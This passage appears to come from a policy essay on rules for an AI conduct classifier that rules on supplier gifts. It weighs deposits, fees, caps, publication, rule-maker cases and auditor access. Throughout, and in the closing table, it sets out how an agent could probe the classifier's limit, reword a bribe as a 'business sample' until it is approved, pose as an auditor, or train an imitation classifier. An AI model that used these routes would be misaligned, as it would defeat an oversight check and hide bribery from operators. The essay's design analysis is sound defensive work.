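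Under such a rule, a favorable verdict on sending a $75 bottle of wine to a customer with no award pending would protect a supplier that did exactly that. It wouldn't protect a supplier that sent a $75 gift card on the morning of an award. An agent could still find the limit in ten queries, but it would need another verdict before relying on what it had learned. An honest planner would also need another verdict, which would cost one cent.

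This does more to stop false descriptions than to stop probing. If an agent tried 50 wordings and got a bribe approved as a "business sample," the verdict would be useless unless the gift really was a sample. The supplier's customers could compare the approved description with what arrived.

The rule needs to specify which differences matter. It would be silly to make a supplier ask again about a $74 bottle after a $75 one was approved. But unless the description had to mention earlier gifts, a supplier could also send the same manager a $75 gift card every Monday and match the approved description each time.

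Limited protection makes hypothetical questions easier to allow, because the operator can answer them without offering any protection. The IRS, for example, may discuss a proposed transaction with a taxpayer before the formal request, but nothing its staff say then binds the agency. It holds these meetings only with named taxpayers who intend to make a request. A classifier could drop that condition and mark each hypothetical verdict as non-binding advice. The agent drafting guidelines could use that advice to write them, then ask for a protected verdict when a real manager retired.

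### Publishing every answer

If 200 suppliers each search for the limit privately, they use 2,000 queries. If the operator publishes every answer, they need only ten in total, and a workshop that has never sent a query learns as much as the largest manufacturer. Publication makes the limit easier to find, but it also prevents one supplier from knowing the limit while its competitors guess.

US agencies publish much of their advice, and some publish the questions too. Federal law requires the Federal Election Commission to make each request for advice public and accept comments for ten days before it answers. In 1970 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures, recommended that the SEC publish its no-action letters on the sale of unregistered stock, except on routine questions. Each letter would state the facts and reasons, and the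 SEC could delete confidential details or delay publication.

Malcolm Mason dissented, arguing that publication would destroy what made the letters useful. If others treated an answer as a precedent, he thought, the staff would have to qualify it carefully and would no longer dare to give quick, informal advice. That danger is smaller with a classifier, which can answer just as quickly whether or not anyone publishes the verdict.

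Confidentiality is harder to manage. A published query about a $60 hamper for a particular customer could reveal to competitors which contract a supplier was pursuing. Removing names would help, but competitors may still recognize the customer if it is the only one in the trade that buys 4,000 desks at a time. Delaying publication by a few months would protect most plans, but a supplier that had searched privately would keep its advantage during that time.

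Publishing queries would also reveal searches for the classifier's boundary. Anyone who saw questions about hampers costing $512, $256, $128 and $64 would recognize the pattern, and the operator could ask the supplier about it. But the log would show which descriptions got harmful gifts approved. The operator would need to correct those mistakes before publishing them, or other suppliers would copy the wording.

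### Hypotheticals written by the rule-maker

The rule-maker can pose the hypothetical questions itself. ACUS recommended that where general rules weren't feasible, the SEC should consider rules limited to illustrative cases, real or hypothetical, with each result explained. Safe harbors in health care serve a similar purpose in a more general form. In 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General said it would invite the public to propose new ones every year.

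A furniture trade body might publish 30 cases. The permitted gifts could include a $50 basket at New Year and a $200 watch for a retiring manager with no contracts left to award. The forbidden gifts would include a $300 hamper for a manager who still awards contracts and a $30 gift card on the morning of a contract award. The agent drafting guidelines would have its answer without sending a query, along with a reason it could apply to other gifts.

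The trade body would also control how much the cases revealed. For managers who still award contracts, the basket and hamper cases leave 250 possible limits, so a search would still take eight queries. If it published a case at every multiple of $50, the search would take six.

Its weakness is that the rule-maker has to think of the right cases. A trade body might not anticipate a question about storing desks for a shortage, so it would have to let suppliers suggest cases. Some would suggest a series of cases, each closer to the limit, but the trade body could decline those or combine them into one example. It could also answer much faster than an agency that collects proposals once a year.

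### A separate channel for auditors

An auditor of a conduct classifier needs to test it on thousands of invented cases. A rule against hypotheticals would prevent this, and caps and fees would make it impractical. The operator could exempt auditors from those rules, but they would also need usage records and notice of every update. According to Hadfield, outsiders who send test questions to a company's model can't see how often real users ask such questions or which filters affect the answers. They also have difficulty telling whether the company later changed the model, or which model received a particular question.

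Someone would have to decide who counts as an auditor. Hadfield proposes licensed private companies that would turn a government's goals into detailed requirements for AI developers and check that developers met them. A similar license could cover classifier audits, and an auditor could lose its license for selling the limit to a supplier. A supplier might still hire a former auditor, who could easily reveal the limit.

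Auditors' access doesn't help an honest planner directly. Its benefit comes later, when the operator corrects the mistakes that the auditors find.

### Agents with their own copy

These rules don't constrain an agent that has its own copy of the classifier. If the model's weights and the written policy are public, the agent can run the ten-query search privately at almost no cost. If the operator keeps both secret, the agent can train an imitation on the classifier's answers, and a published log would supply the training data. The imitation might be wrong near the limit, but a few official queries could correct it.

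The agent could then send one official query, about a $75 bottle of wine it was going to buy. It could truthfully certify its intention, get its deposit back and stay under any cap. The operator could still decide what protection the official verdict gave, since other firms would have no reason to accept a verdict from a private copy.

| Design | Effect on the ten-query search | Cost to an honest planner | How an agent can get around it |
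|---|---|---|---|
| Signed intent with a $50 deposit | Up to 45 queries for an agent willing to lose $100, or 11 for $250 | Money tied up and some wrongful losses; hypotheticals cost $50 or go unanswered | Start with the highest price and buy the first gift permitted |
| Signed evidence for each act | Same number, but each query needs new signatures | Delay; no answers for guidelines | Document a real gift chosen for its price |
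| Fee of $20 per query | Same number, for $200 | Heavy for small suppliers | Spread the cost over many gifts, or share answers |
| Three queries a month | Same number, over four months | Small for one gift, large for guidelines | Pool answers or use several identities |
| No answers near the limit | None if the limit is in the middle of the silent range; otherwise hides the exact figure | Real gifts near the limit get no verdict | Find the edges of the silent range |
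| Random verdicts near the limit | Adds about 30 queries if the noise is fresh; fixed noise can hide the exact figure | Wrong verdicts on real gifts | Repeat the query if the noise is fresh |
| Protection for one act only | None | One more query before each gift | Repeat an approved gift, unless earlier gifts count |
| Publishing every answer | Ten queries serve the whole trade | Competitors may learn of plans | Search privately before publication |
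| Cases written by the rule-maker | Saves an agent two to four queries | None, but unusual questions go unanswered | Suggest cases that close in on the limit |
| Auditors' channel | None for ordinary agents | None | Pose as an auditor or hire a former one |
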